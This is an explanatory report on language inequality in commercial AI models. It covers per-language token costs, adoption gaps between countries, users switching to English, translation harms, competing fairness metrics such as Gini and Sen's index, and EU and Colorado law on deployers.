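Companies, clinics and public agencies that build services on commercial language models usually pay by the token, so a language that needs more tokens for the same work costs them more. People on free plans or flat subscriptions do not pay by the token, but they depend on services whose developers do. Hakimov and colleagues calculated the cost of their dialogue games in each language from token counts and July 2026 list prices. With results pooled over all nine models, the median non-English language cost 31% more than English and scored 10% lower.

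If both medians described the same model in the same language, a dollar would buy 0.90/1.31, or 69%, of what it buys in English. But they need not describe the same model, and in Irish they do not. The median model paid 2.2 times its English cost for Irish and returned 58% of its English score, which suggests that a dollar buys about 26% as much. The cost figure is that of GPT-5.4, which kept 92% of its English score. The score figure is that of Qwen3.6, which paid 2.7 times its English cost. It is safer to calculate the value for each model separately:

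value = (score / cost in the language) / (score / cost in English)

For Irish, this gives 0.42 for GPT-5.4 and 0.22 for Qwen3.6, which is also the median of the nine models.

| Language | Cost of GPT-5.4's full run | Value: GPT-5.4 | Value: Claude Opus 4.8 | Value: GLM-5.2 | Value: Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | $24.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Chinese | $26.10 | 0.94 | 1.02 | 3.19 | 1.05 |
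| Finnish | $30.20 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 1.08 |
| Latvian | $32.10 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Maltese | $33.10 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Spanish | $33.20 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 1.13 | 1.82 |
| Irish | $53.80 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Lithuanian | $53.60 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.66 |

Hakimov and colleagues' bills for GPT-5.4 were 22% to 34% higher for Finnish, Maltese and Estonian than for English. They write that speakers of these languages pay roughly twice as much as English speakers for the same task, but that estimate is based on tokens per word, which exaggerates the cost of languages with long words.

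Closely related languages can cost very different amounts to use. Latvian and Lithuanian, both Baltic languages, need similar numbers of tokens per word, but Lithuanian cost 67% more than Latvian with GPT-5.4 and more than twice as much with Opus 4.8. Longer games or a fault in the translated prompts could explain the difference, and each language had only one run.

A low cost can also result from failure, because a game that breaks off early uses fewer tokens. Mistral-Large-3's Irish run cost slightly less than its English one ($1.95 against $2.00) but scored only about a third as high.

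Cost depends more on which models work in a language than on the price of a token. A developer who needs a score of at least 60 could get it from DeepSeek-V4-Pro for $2.67 in English and $5.03 in Maltese. In Irish, the cheapest model to reach 60 was GPT-5.4, at $53.80. That is 20 times the English price, mostly because the developer has to use a more expensive model.

Extra tokens also make answers slower, because a model generates one token at a time. Hakimov and colleagues did not measure speed, but at an assumed 50 tokens per second, an English answer of 400 tokens would take 8 seconds. With the token ratios for GPT-4o's tokenizer, the same answer would take about 16 seconds in Telugu and 65 in Shan. A Telugu conversation also fills the context window after about half as many turns as an English one.

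### Who uses AI, and in which language

Many people cannot use these systems in any language. The World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) reports that 2.2 billion people are offline and that less than 1% of ChatGPT use comes from low-income countries. Microsoft estimates that 27.5% of people aged 15 to 64 in developed countries used generative AI in early 2026, compared with 15.4% in developing ones. The gap had grown by 1.5 percentage points since the second half of 2025, according to The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026).

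The gap persists even among people who are online. Mahler, Wang and Weber (2026) report in *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* that in May 2025 internet users in high-income countries visited ChatGPT nearly 50 times as often as those in low-income countries. The price of mobile data is one obstacle. In low-income countries, a 5-gigabyte mobile package costs more than 15% of an average person's budget, and food already takes about 60%.

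Countries with poorly supported languages also tend to be poor, so the effect of language is hard to isolate. Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025), in *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, compared 147 countries and territories. In those they classed as low-resource, 9.9% of working-age people used AI, against 21.3% elsewhere. After adjusting for income, electricity, internet access and age, they found a remaining difference of 2.1 percentage points, or about 20% of the low-resource countries' level of use (95% interval 4% to 38%).

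This is moderate evidence that language matters in its own right. Two of the four statistical methods gave intervals that just included zero. The classification is also rough, because it assigns each country a single dominant language. Nigeria, Kenya and the Democratic Republic of the Congo count as high-resource, presumably because English or French is official there, although most of their people speak other languages at home. Indonesia counts as low-resource, although the same paper lists Indonesian as a mid-resource language. Misra and colleagues report that other ways of classifying countries gave similar or larger effects.

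Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption 2025* attributes South Korea's rise from 25th to 18th place in AI adoption partly to models that had become better at Korean. This suggests that better language support can increase use, but the report also credits government policy and popular consumer features.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that over half of active users on individual plans of ChatGPT, the largest AI service, now write mainly in a language other than English. The most common of these languages are Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic. Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese have grown fastest as a share of users since July 2023. The growth ranking covers only languages with at least a million users, so it leaves out most African and indigenous American languages.

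Hindi is missing from the top three, although it has far more speakers than Portuguese. Data from India suggests a reason. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who were paid to donate their full ChatGPT histories. The table shows the percentage of conversations in the most common language.

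| Country | Most common language | Getting a task done | Sharing feelings or reflections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | English | 96.2 | 85.4 |
| India | English | 88.6 | 68.7 |
| Pakistan | English | 86.7 | 73.9 |
| Brazil | Portuguese | 85.2 | 76.3 |

The language of informal messages is harder for a program to identify, which may explain part of the drop in all four countries. Differences in topic explain much of the rest. When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared conversations on the same topic, the typical difference shrank to 0.8 points. Health conversations in India, for example, were about 68% English whether people were asking for information or describing how they felt. The Brazilian figures are also evidence against the idea that people use English for work and switch to their own language for personal matters, because Portuguese is the home language there and its share falls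 too.

The donors were mostly young, did paid online tasks and were comfortable with technology, so they probably used more English than their neighbours. The language detector also performs poorly on Hindi and Urdu written in Latin letters.

### Why speakers switch to English

The clearest evidence that people switch languages to use AI comes from the Caribbean islands of Curaçao and Aruba. Most people there speak Papiamentu or Papiamento, two written forms of one creole language, as well as Dutch, English and Spanish. For *Beyond Bilingual* (2026), Bush, Minnaar and colleagues asked 42 university students which language they preferred in different settings. The most common choice was Papiamentu/o with friends (83.3%) and family (73.8%), and Dutch at university (59.5%), but 66.7% chose English for AI.

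The students also held two short conversations with a chatbot. Papiamentu/o and Spanish made up 15% of their messages about university life and 24% of those about local food and culture, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The chatbot always opened in English, and people tend to reply in the language they are addressed in, so the experiment probably overstates the use of English. The students' reports about their usual habits are less affected by this.

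Multilingual people probably use English with language models partly because they expect it to work better. Bush and colleagues cite an earlier study in which multilingual people avoided languages they did not expect a system to handle. Cohere's *How users are impacted around the world by AI's cultural gaps* (2026) reports on the AI company's own survey, in which many users said they had to switch from their main language to English. Cohere sells multilingual models, so it has an interest in that finding. Habit and schooling also matter. Someone who studied accounting in English may not know the terms in Yoruba, and would write in English even if the model handled Yoruba perfectly.

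Worldwide use fits the explanation based on quality. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) covers 686,722 conversations with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot from 2024. In Asia and Africa, the share of users who wrote mainly in English was larger than the estimated share of the population who know English. In Europe and the Americas, it was generally smaller.

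They also compared how much each language was used in the conversations with the average score of 15 models on a translated exam in that language. Most languages scoring below about 65 were used less than a hundredth as much as English, and above that score, use rose with the score. African languages averaged 41.3 and were almost absent from the conversations.

This looks like a threshold below which a model is not worth using. But wealth and the amount of text online could raise both scores and use, and Daepp and Slaughter do not claim to have found a cause. Models have also improved a lot since 2024. A better test would compare use in one language before and after a much stronger model becomes available.

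When users switch to English because a model works better in it, demand for their own language looks smaller than it is. Suppose 70 of 100 users would rather write in Papiamentu, but 80% of them switch to English. The company then records only 14 Papiamentu users. If it allocates spending across languages in proportion to these numbers, Papiamentu gets a fifth of what actual demand would justify, the model stays weak in Papiamentu, and people keep switching.

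Daniel Björkegren, an economist writing for the Center for Global Development, a research institute, proposes that AI companies publish the share of each country's requests made in each language, alongside the share of people there who speak it as a first language. He also wants to know how often requests fail or users give up in each language. Those figures would help distinguish people who prefer English from people who tried their own language first.

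Switching languages can also do harm that test scores don't measure. In Massey University's *AI speaks English* (2026), the computer scientist Surangika Ranathunga warns that people will drift towards the languages AI supports best, and that other languages could decline as a result. This is a prediction, and the effect of AI would be hard to separate from that of schools, migration and television, which have pushed people towards larger languages for generations.

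### Observed harms and inferred risks

Much of the evidence consists of low test scores, which show that a model makes mistakes but not that those mistakes harm anyone. Harm requires someone to act on a mistake or lose something because of it.

Health and wellness was the largest topic in the Indian and Brazilian conversations that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected, so wrong answers would reach people who rely on them. *Promoting health equity through linguistic justice*, a 2026 review, reports that models' accuracy on medical licensing exams drops notably in low-resource languages. The risk to patients is inferred from these exams, which don't measure what patients ask, whether they follow the advice, or whether they also see a doctor.

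Well-resourced languages may face little of this risk. *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* (2025) tested GPT-4o and Meditron3, a medical model, on 4,917 cases in ten languages and found similar performance in all of them. Each of the ten makes up about 1% or more of Common Crawl, so the result provides no evidence about less-resourced languages such as Yoruba or Amharic.

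**Education.** In two thirds of the countries that Daepp and Slaughter studied, most users used Copilot mainly for schooling, and this use was more common in poorer countries. Weak answers in local languages would therefore affect students heavily. Ranathunga's team has observed errors in teaching material, such as a mathematics problem in which a traveller brings Ceylon tea from Britain to Sri Lanka as a gift. The arithmetic is correct, but the story makes no sense to a child in Sri Lanka, where the tea is grown. The example does not show whether such material makes students learn less.

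**Public services.** Ranathunga says that Sri Lanka mostly relies on tools such as Google Translate, which perform poorly in low-resource languages and send data abroad. The poor translations have been observed, but the claim that they cause residents to lose benefits or miss deadlines is an inference.

An agency could keep control of its data by running an open-weight model on its own computers, but the quality may be much worse. In the Irish dialogue games, the best open-weight model got less than half of GPT-5.4's score.

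**Asylum and legal translation.** In at least one reported case, a translation error harmed an identifiable person. The news site Rest of World reported in 2023 that a Pashto speaker had lost an asylum claim in the United States after translation software changed "I" to "we" in her written statement, which then contradicted her interview. One case cannot establish how often this happens, but it illustrates why average translation scores are a poor guide to legal risk, since a single wrong pronoun barely affects them.

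The Guardian reported in 2017 that Israeli police had arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his Arabic "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew. They released him after a few hours. Like the asylum case, this involved dedicated translation software rather than a chatbot.

There is only indirect evidence that current language models would moderate some languages less accurately than others. The automated grader in the joint government test led by Singapore was less reliable in Japanese and Telugu than in English. A platform that used a similar model to moderate posts would probably make more mistakes in those two languages, removing harmless posts or leaving harmful ones up.

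These harms fall unevenly on speakers of the same language. A bilingual lawyer in Nairobi can switch to English and lose little, but someone who speaks only a local language doesn't have that option and is also less likely to appear in the usage data.

### Compared with what people had before

A model that is worse in Yoruba than in English may still be the best source of information a Yoruba speaker has ever had. Comparing it only with the English version misses this. For people who could otherwise get no answer at all, the model helps on balance if its accuracy is above

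a = H / (B + H)

where B is the benefit of a right answer and H is the harm of a wrong one. If the two are equal, 50% accuracy is enough. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, as it might for the dose of a medicine, the model needs 90%. The same model can therefore be useful for homework and dangerous for prescriptions.

Some evidence supports the optimistic view. Björkegren's team found that a group of teachers in Sierra Leone used a custom chatbot more often than web search. They mostly looked up facts, and also asked for help with lesson plans, insurance claims and difficult conversations with supervisors. The teachers evidently found it useful, but frequent use does not show that the answers were right or that their pupils learned more.

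In the Pakistani conversations that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella studied, translation between Urdu and English was the largest single topic, at 7.2%. These users turn to the model partly for access to English documents that they would otherwise have to pay someone to translate.

For health questions, the alternative to a language model is often a search engine. *Bilingual Performance of Large Language Models in Answering Consumer Health Questions* cites earlier research in which language models answered about 80% of yes/no health questions correctly, and search engines 50% to 70%. A model that lost 15 points in a smaller language would still match a typical search engine, which would probably also do worse in that language because there are fewer pages to find. But a chatbot's mistakes may be harder to notice, because it gives one fluent answer instead of several sources that a reader can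 compare.

The most informative comparison is between a model's answers and the help people can actually get. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected 5,609 questions from 101 community health workers in Rwanda and compared the answers of five models with those of local clinicians. Education and public services need similar tests.

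The argument from improvement can justify offering an imperfect model to people who have nothing better, but it does not justify replacing an interpreter or a nurse with one unless it does the job at least as well.

### Paying for language data

Market demand gives companies little reason to collect data in small languages. To measure this, Hakimov and colleagues calculated each language's economic footprint by adding up the output of the countries where it is official, weighted by the share of people who speak it:

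footprint = Σ GDP of country × (speakers in country / population of country)

A country with an output of $500 billion, where 40% of people speak the language, adds $200 billion to the language's footprint. For all seven open-weight models, scores tended to rise with the footprint, although only two of the correlations were statistically significant. The two commercial models showed no such link. A language with a small market can still be served well, but its speakers then depend on a few companies whose reasons for serving them could change.

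Public and charitable funders are trying to fill the gap. The Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language* (2026) is a joint commitment by about 60 partners, whose goal is for an estimated 3.4 billion speakers of under-represented languages to be able to use AI in their own language and voice within five years. The partners include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, the OpenAI Foundation, UNICEF and the World Bank, as well as African and Indian language groups such as Masakhane and AI4Bharat. In the first year, they plan to build shared datasets under open licences, develop benchmarks, turn the data into working tools, and agree on responsible practices.

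The commitment includes no funding amounts or list of languages. It also sets no minimum quality, so a model that answers in Wolof but is often wrong might count towards the 3.4 billion. Benchmarks could fix this if the partners publish results for each language, not just a total.

Building translation datasets is slow. Ranathunga's team spent three years on one with more than 100,000 sentences in Sinhala, Tamil and English, with initial funding from Google. Meta's NLLB translation project treats a language as well resourced only if it has at least a million translated sentence pairs. A smaller dataset can still be useful if it meets a specific need, and the Sri Lankan government is considering translation systems that could build on this one.

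The World Bank favours "small AI", meaning light applications that run on ordinary phones with little or no internet connection. Mahler and colleagues give the example of a tool that identifies crop diseases from a photo. Such applications would reduce the cost of mobile data, but small language models do worse than larger ones in languages with little text. A small model for Hausa-speaking farmers will work only if someone first pays for good Hausa training data on farming.

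### Consent and ownership

Collecting more text raises the question of who agreed to it. Consent has taken different forms in research on usage. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella paid people who chose to hand over their histories, and a program removed names and contact details before the files left their devices. Daepp and Slaughter used anonymised Copilot conversations under terms of use that permitted research. Both studies went through an ethics review, but only the people in the first decided whether to take part in that particular study.

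Consent is even harder to get for a language, because no single speaker owns it. A storyteller who agrees to a recording cannot consent for others who tell the same story. It may also be unclear who could. Papiamentu/o, for example, has two official spellings and speakers under separate governments, and no single government could represent them all.

The joint commitment promises consent, data sovereignty and local ownership, but it also calls for non-proprietary data to be "open to every builder". These aims can conflict. Data sovereignty means that a community or country can refuse a use of its data or set conditions on it. It gives up most of that power if it releases the data under a fully open licence, because a foreign company can then train a commercial model on the data as freely as a local start-up can, and with far more computing power. The community may then pay per token for a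 service built on its own recordings.

Closed data can also keep a language out of the models its speakers already use, because small developers and university researchers may never get access if every community negotiates separately. Ranathunga argues for sharing datasets, code and models openly, but also for countries to build and host their own systems. These aims are compatible only if local institutions have the money and computing power to use what they share. According to Mahler and colleagues, high-income countries had 77% of the world's data-centre capacity in June 2025, and low-income countries had less than 0.1%.

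## Standards for judging fairness between languages

A developer rarely has one model that beats its rivals in every language, so choosing the fairest model means deciding how to weigh a gain in one language against a loss in another. People who weigh these differently can disagree about which model is fairer even if they agree on every score.

Suppose there are only two languages, one with 900 million speakers and one with 100 million, and nobody speaks both. Model A scores 0.9 in the large language and 0.5 in the small one. Model B scores 0.8 and 0.7, and model C scores 0.4 in both.

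| Standard | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over speakers | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| Average over languages | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Worst-off language | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Gini coefficient (0 = equal) | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Sen's welfare index | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.40 |

Model A is best for the average speaker, and model B is best by the average over languages, the score of the worst-off language and Sen's index. Model C has a perfect Gini coefficient, but speakers of both languages would be better off with either of the other models.

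### Averages and their weights

The two averages are the ends of a scale that Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, set out. They first divide a system's performance in language ℓ by the best possible performance, which gives its utility u_ℓ. They then weight each language by its number of speakers n_ℓ, raised to an adjustable power τ:

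d_ℓ = n_ℓ^τ / Σ_k n_k^τ

M_τ = Σ_ℓ d_ℓ · u_ℓ

Every speaker counts equally when τ = 1, and every language counts equally when τ = 0. At τ = 0.5, the large language in the example has a weight of 30/(30 + 10), or 75%, so model A scores 0.80 and model B 0.78. Model B scores higher than model A when τ is below about 0.32, so the ranking depends on the choice of τ, and no fact about the models determines the right value.

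The choice of average also affects which language to improve first. Making model A perfect in the large language would add 0.09 to the average over speakers, while raising its score in the small language to 0.9 would add 0.04. The same changes would add 0.05 and 0.20 to the average over languages. When Blasi and colleagues ranked real languages by potential gain, weighting by speakers favoured Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish, which technology already serves fairly well. Intermediate weights favoured languages such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba, and near-equal weights favoured very small ones, such as Warlpiri and North Sami.

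The amount of research on each language does not closely match any of these weightings. Blasi and colleagues found that the economic output of a language's users predicted the number of papers about it better than the number of users did.

### The worst-off language

In *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?*, Choudhury and Deshpande (2021) recommend choosing the model with the highest score in its weakest language. They take the idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a just society gives priority to its worst-off members. If two models tie, the higher score in the second-weakest language breaks the tie, and so on.

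Judging models by their weakest language can reverse a ranking based on averages. In one test of grammatical tagging that Choudhury and Deshpande re-examined, the models XLM-R and MMTE averaged 72.6 and 72.3. But XLM-R scored only 15.9 in its weakest language, compared with 43.1 for MMTE. More recently, in the dialogue games, Gemma-4 had a higher average than Qwen3.6 (50.3 against 46.9), but its lowest score was 16.9, compared with 32.4 for Qwen3.6.

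Choudhury and Deshpande give a practical argument for this rule as well as a moral one. The right weights for averaging across languages are uncertain and can change after release, as new groups start using a model. A cautious developer could therefore judge each model by the least favourable weights, which put all the weight on its weakest language.

Their mathematical argument assumes, among other things, that applying the same increasing function to every score should not change a ranking. This matters because nobody knows whether a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 helps users as much as a rise from 0.8 to 0.9. Ranking by the lowest score always meets this condition, but ranking by the average can fail it.

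The rule can still lead to a bad choice. If a medical service needs a score of at least 0.85 to be safe, model A is good enough for 900 million people and model B for nobody, yet the rule selects model B. The rule also depends on a single score, which may be wrong. GPT-5.4's weakest language in the dialogue games was Romanian, possibly because of a faulty test. Choudhury and Deshpande advise checking such outliers before applying any standard.

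### Measuring inequality

*Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (Khanuja, Ruder and Talukdar, 2022) proposes using the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. Researchers apply the same formula to token counts, but here it is applied to scores. Model A's two scores differ by 0.4, and the formula counts this difference once in each direction, for a total of 0.8. Dividing the total by 2n²μ, where n is the number of languages and μ is their average score, gives a coefficient G of 0.8/(2 × 4 × 0.7), or 0.14. With two languages the coefficient cannot exceed 0.5, so 0.14 is a larger inequality than it looks.

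Khanuja and colleagues rejected the standard deviation because it depends on the overall level of the scores. In the dialogue games, for example, Hakimov and colleagues reported a standard deviation across the 30 languages of 4.9 points for GPT-5.4 and 4.7 for Apertus, which makes Apertus look slightly more equal. But Apertus averaged only 16.0, with scores from 2.3 to 23.0. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average, is 0.06 for GPT-5.4 and 0.29 for Apertus.

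The Gini coefficient avoids this problem because it stays the same when all scores are multiplied by the same number. It is therefore also the same for model A and a model that scores half as much in both languages. *Differential Privacy, Linguistic Fairness, and Training Data Influence* (2023) defines a model as fair if its prediction error has zero variance across languages, an even simpler standard that model C could also meet.

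Gini values also depend heavily on what a test includes:

- **Languages left out.** If a third language exists in which model A scores zero, its Gini coefficient rises from 0.14 to 0.43. A developer who tests only the languages a model supports will therefore report less inequality.
- **Guessing.** If the scores come from questions with four options, correcting for guessing lowers model A's scores to 0.87 and 0.33 and raises its coefficient to 0.22.
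- **Accuracy or errors.** A model that scores 0.98 in one language and 0.96 in another has a coefficient of 0.005 for accuracy. For error rates, which are twice as high in the second language, the coefficient is 0.17.

The last effect matters most for the strongest models, whose accuracy scores are now so close together that the index will show almost no inequality.

Sen's welfare index, named after the economist Amartya Sen, reduces the average score in proportion to inequality:

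W = μ(1 − G)

For model A, this is 0.70 × (1 − 0.14), or 0.60. With two languages, the result equals a weighted average in which the weaker language has a weight of three quarters. With more languages, the weights fall steadily from the weakest to the strongest. A model that is worse than another in every language therefore gets a lower score, so model C ranks last.

Uppadhyay and colleagues, who criticise such indices for not explaining the causes of a gap, calculated them for seven open-weight models. On understanding tests, Sarvam-30B and Aya Expanse 32B had almost the same Gini coefficient (0.110 and 0.112), but their average scores were 0.354 and 0.562. Sen's index separated them clearly, at 0.325 and 0.502. On reasoning tests, each standard selected a different model:

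| Model | Average over languages | Gini coefficient | Sen's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 32B | 0.677 | 0.120 | 0.598 |
| Sarvam-105B | 0.648 | 0.075 | 0.599 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.647 | 0.119 | 0.602 |

The three Sen values are too close to establish a winner. They also differ slightly from the values you would calculate from the other two columns, because Uppadhyay and colleagues calculated each index for each benchmark and then averaged the results.

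A single index leaves out too much to be used alone. *GlobalBench* (2023), a project for tracking progress across languages, reports the Gini coefficient alongside average utility. Khanuja and colleagues combine the two measures to choose which languages to label data in. At each step, their program adds an example in the language that most increases the sum of speaker-weighted average utility and the reduction in inequality.

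### Comparing a model with what is achievable

*Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Hu, Vulić and Korhonen, 2025) defines a model as fair if it lets every language reach the level that is realistic with current resources, even if scores differ between languages. The paper describes this standard as equal opportunity instead of equal outcome.

They estimate that level from the scores of many models, with the same kind of sum that Uppadhyay and colleagues used. Leaving out the strength of the individual model and random variation gives the performance potential, which is the score they would expect from an average model:

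potential = μ + α_ℓ + β_t

performance realisation ratio = actual score / potential

A model's disparity is the coefficient of variation of this ratio across languages and tasks. Suppose the potentials in the two-language example are 0.9 and 0.5. Model A has a ratio of 1 in both languages, so it counts as perfectly fair. Model B has ratios of 0.89 and 1.40, so it counts as unequal, even though it performs much better in the small language.

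Hu and colleagues applied the method to 1,364 published scores from MEGA, a collection of multilingual tests, covering 11 datasets and 13 model variants. "Translated" means that the test questions were translated into English.

| Model | Average ratio | Disparity |
|---|---|---|
| TULRv6-XXL | 1.35 | 0.16 |
| MuRIL | 1.21 | 0.08 |
| XLM-R Large | 1.15 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4, translated | 1.11 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4 | 1.07 | 0.23 |
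| mBERT | 1.04 | 0.19 |
| BLOOMZ | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| mT5-Base | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| text-davinci-003, translated | 0.97 | 0.13 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, translated | 0.91 | 0.18 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| XGLM | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.68 | 0.46 |

A higher average did not guarantee a smaller disparity. GPT-4 had a higher average ratio than the much smaller mBERT and mT5-Base but also a larger disparity. XGLM had the second-lowest average and one of the smallest disparities, much like model C. But some models did better than others on both measures. TULRv6-XXL had the highest average and less disparity than GPT-4, and OpenAI's models improved on both measures from text-davinci-003 to GPT-4. Translating the questions into English reduced GPT-4's disparity by more than half.

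The comparison between models is rough. Some had extra training for the tasks, while the OpenAI models were given only a few examples. MuRIL was built for Indian languages, so its low disparity may reflect a narrower test. All the models date from 2023 or earlier. The statistical model also assumes that a language is equally hard for every model and in every task, and its errors failed two standard checks. The ranking by average ratio did not change when Hu and colleagues removed the ten most extreme scores.

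The method is more convincing for comparing languages that appear in different tests. Haitian Creole ranked tenth by average score because it appeared only in an easy dataset, but it fell to 34th of 53 once the analysis adjusted for difficulty. The language rankings also correlated well with those from two other test collections (0.87 and 0.79).

Judging a model against a language's "potential" has a serious flaw as a standard of fairness, because the potential is only the average score of current models. If every developer neglects a language, its potential falls and the neglect looks fair. In the dialogue games, the nine models averaged 61.9 in English and 38.4 in Irish. A model with those scores would be perfectly fair by this standard. GPT-5.4's ratios to these averages would be 1.48 in English and 2.21 in Irish, so its unusually good Irish would count as a disparity. The best score any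 model has reached would be a better guide to what is achievable.

### Family, language, speaker or community

All these standards need a unit to compare. Language family and genus are poor choices because an average over related languages can hide a failure in one of them. In the dialogue games, Mistral-Large-3 averaged 25.8 across the two Semitic languages but scored 12.3 in Maltese. Counting each family equally would also give Indo-European, with billions of speakers, the same weight as a family with a few thousand. Families and genera are still useful for choosing which languages to test, because a sample of only European languages would miss many kinds of structure and script.

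Choudhury and Deshpande distinguish between a language as an entity with its own vocabulary and grammar, and a language as a group of people. If the unit of comparison is the language, it makes sense to give every language equal weight and test them all on the same tasks. Most benchmarks measure fairness only in this sense. If the unit is the speakers, the technology should be judged by whether it helps them, and speakers of one language may need speech recognition more than exam-style question answering.

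Speaker counts can also include multilingual people more than once. The figures that Khanuja and colleagues use for English and 22 Indian languages include second- and third-language speakers, and they add up to about 1.57 billion, which is more than India's population. One alternative is to count each person once, in the language that serves them best. If 60 million of the small language's 100 million speakers also spoke the large one, model A's average would rise from 0.86 to 0.88. But this method assumes that switching languages does not disadvantage them.

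Models can also serve speakers of the same language unequally. *Are Pretrained Multilingual Models Equally Fair Across Languages?* (Cabello Piqueras and Søgaard, 2022) compared how well three older models predicted missing words for groups that differed in gender and native language. The groups fared almost equally in Spanish but very unequally in German. Blasi and colleagues found that question-answering systems were about 10% less useful to speakers of Coastal Swahili in Tanzania than to Swahili speakers in Kenya. The systems also worked less well in spoken varieties of Arabic than in Modern Standard Arabic.

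It is most practical to publish scores by language, provided that developers also check each language's main varieties. Harm is better judged by what happens to individual speakers, especially those who cannot switch to another language. Decisions about collecting data belong with the community, which may have good reasons to refuse. A low score is not necessarily unfair if a language's speakers do not want companies to train on their recordings.

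### The case for and against a duty of parity

The main argument for parity is that people do not choose their first language. Choudhury and Deshpande describe a view that separates luck from work. A language's similarity to English is luck, so speakers should not get worse performance because of it, but differences that reflect the work put into building resources for a language are acceptable. On this view, most of today's gaps might be fair, because they follow the amount of text more closely than grammar. But a Yoruba speaker controls neither Yoruba's word order nor how much data researchers have collected, so both are luck for that speaker.

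EU law offers a precedent for equal treatment regardless of cost. Under Article 41(4) of the Charter of Fundamental Rights, anyone who writes to the EU's institutions in a treaty language "must have an answer in the same language". There are 24 treaty languages, and Maltese has the same status as German. *Language rights as a general principle of community law* traces this right to a treaty article that gave it only to EU citizens, whereas the Charter gives it to everyone.

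The precedent applies to the EU's own institutions. According to the European Commission's *Know your rights*, national authorities have to comply with the Charter only when they implement EU law. The precedent does not oblige a private company to offer a chatbot in Maltese, and it does not cover Catalan, which has many more speakers than Maltese but is not a treaty language. The article guarantees an answer but does not specify its quality. If an EU institution used GLM-5.2 to answer letters in Irish, the model's weakest language in the dialogue games, the institution could comply with the wording while giving Irish speakers a much worse service.

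The main argument against parity is that money spent on a small language might help more people if a developer spent it on a larger one that models also handle badly. If it cost $5 million to bring a language up to the level of English, that would be 5 cents per speaker for a language with 100 million speakers and $50 for one with 100,000. Even equal scores would not mean equal service while token costs differ between languages, so *Equity with Efficiency* (2026) judges tokenizers partly by the Gini coefficient of those costs.

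A strict duty of parity could also make some people worse off without helping anyone, because a developer could satisfy it by lowering model A's score in the large language to 0.5. Choudhury and Deshpande similarly warn that insisting on equal accuracy can lead to choosing a worse model.

Cost is a weaker excuse for poor performance in a language when a model has reached parity in it, as GPT-5.4 did in Maltese in the dialogue games. Hakimov and colleagues conclude that parity is achievable, though not with public web text alone. A small developer may lack the data or money to match that result, but a leading company would need a better reason for failing badly in an official EU language.

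A duty to perform adequately in each language is easier to defend than a duty to perform equally well in all of them. The level required depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. The duty is strongest for public bodies, because residents cannot take their tax or benefits claims to a competitor. A public body that cannot reach the required level in a language can still provide an interpreter. Companies that sell general-purpose models have a weaker duty to serve every language, but they should at least publish scores by language so that buyers know which languages a model handles poorly.

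### What the law requires of deployers

No law discussed here sets a minimum accuracy for each language. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the EU's AI Act covers both providers, which develop AI systems or put them on the market, and deployers, which use them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, amended the Act in July 2026 and is now in force. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new starting date for the rules on high-risk systems listed in Annex III. That list includes systems for hiring, education and access to public benefits.

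One amendment allows deployers to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias that could lead to illegal discrimination. A deployer can therefore use such data to check whether a system disadvantages an ethnic group whose members mostly write in another language. But the paragraph "does not create any obligation" to look for such bias, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

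General discrimination law may still apply. EU law prohibits private services from discriminating by ethnic origin, including through practices that seem neutral but put one group at a disadvantage. Someone who received poor service from a system in Romani could claim discrimination, but would have to connect the language to ethnic origin and show that the practice had no adequate justification.

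Colorado went further in its 2024 AI law, which defined algorithmic discrimination to include unlawful treatment or effects that disadvantage people because of "limited proficiency in the English language", according to the original wording reproduced in a Colorado General Assembly bill. Developers and deployers would have had to take care to avoid such discrimination. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the state replaced the law on 14 May 2026, before it took effect, and dropped that duty. The new law starts on 1 January 2027 and covers only automated systems used in "consequential decisions". *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the US privacy group EPIC, adds that deployers no longer have to set up risk management programmes.

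Existing bans on discrimination still apply in Colorado, but someone harmed by a system's poor Spanish will usually find out only after the decision. Without a duty to test beforehand, the deployer may not know about the problem either. Developers' voluntary promises to test more languages do not solve this, because they do not cover how a particular employer or agency uses a model.
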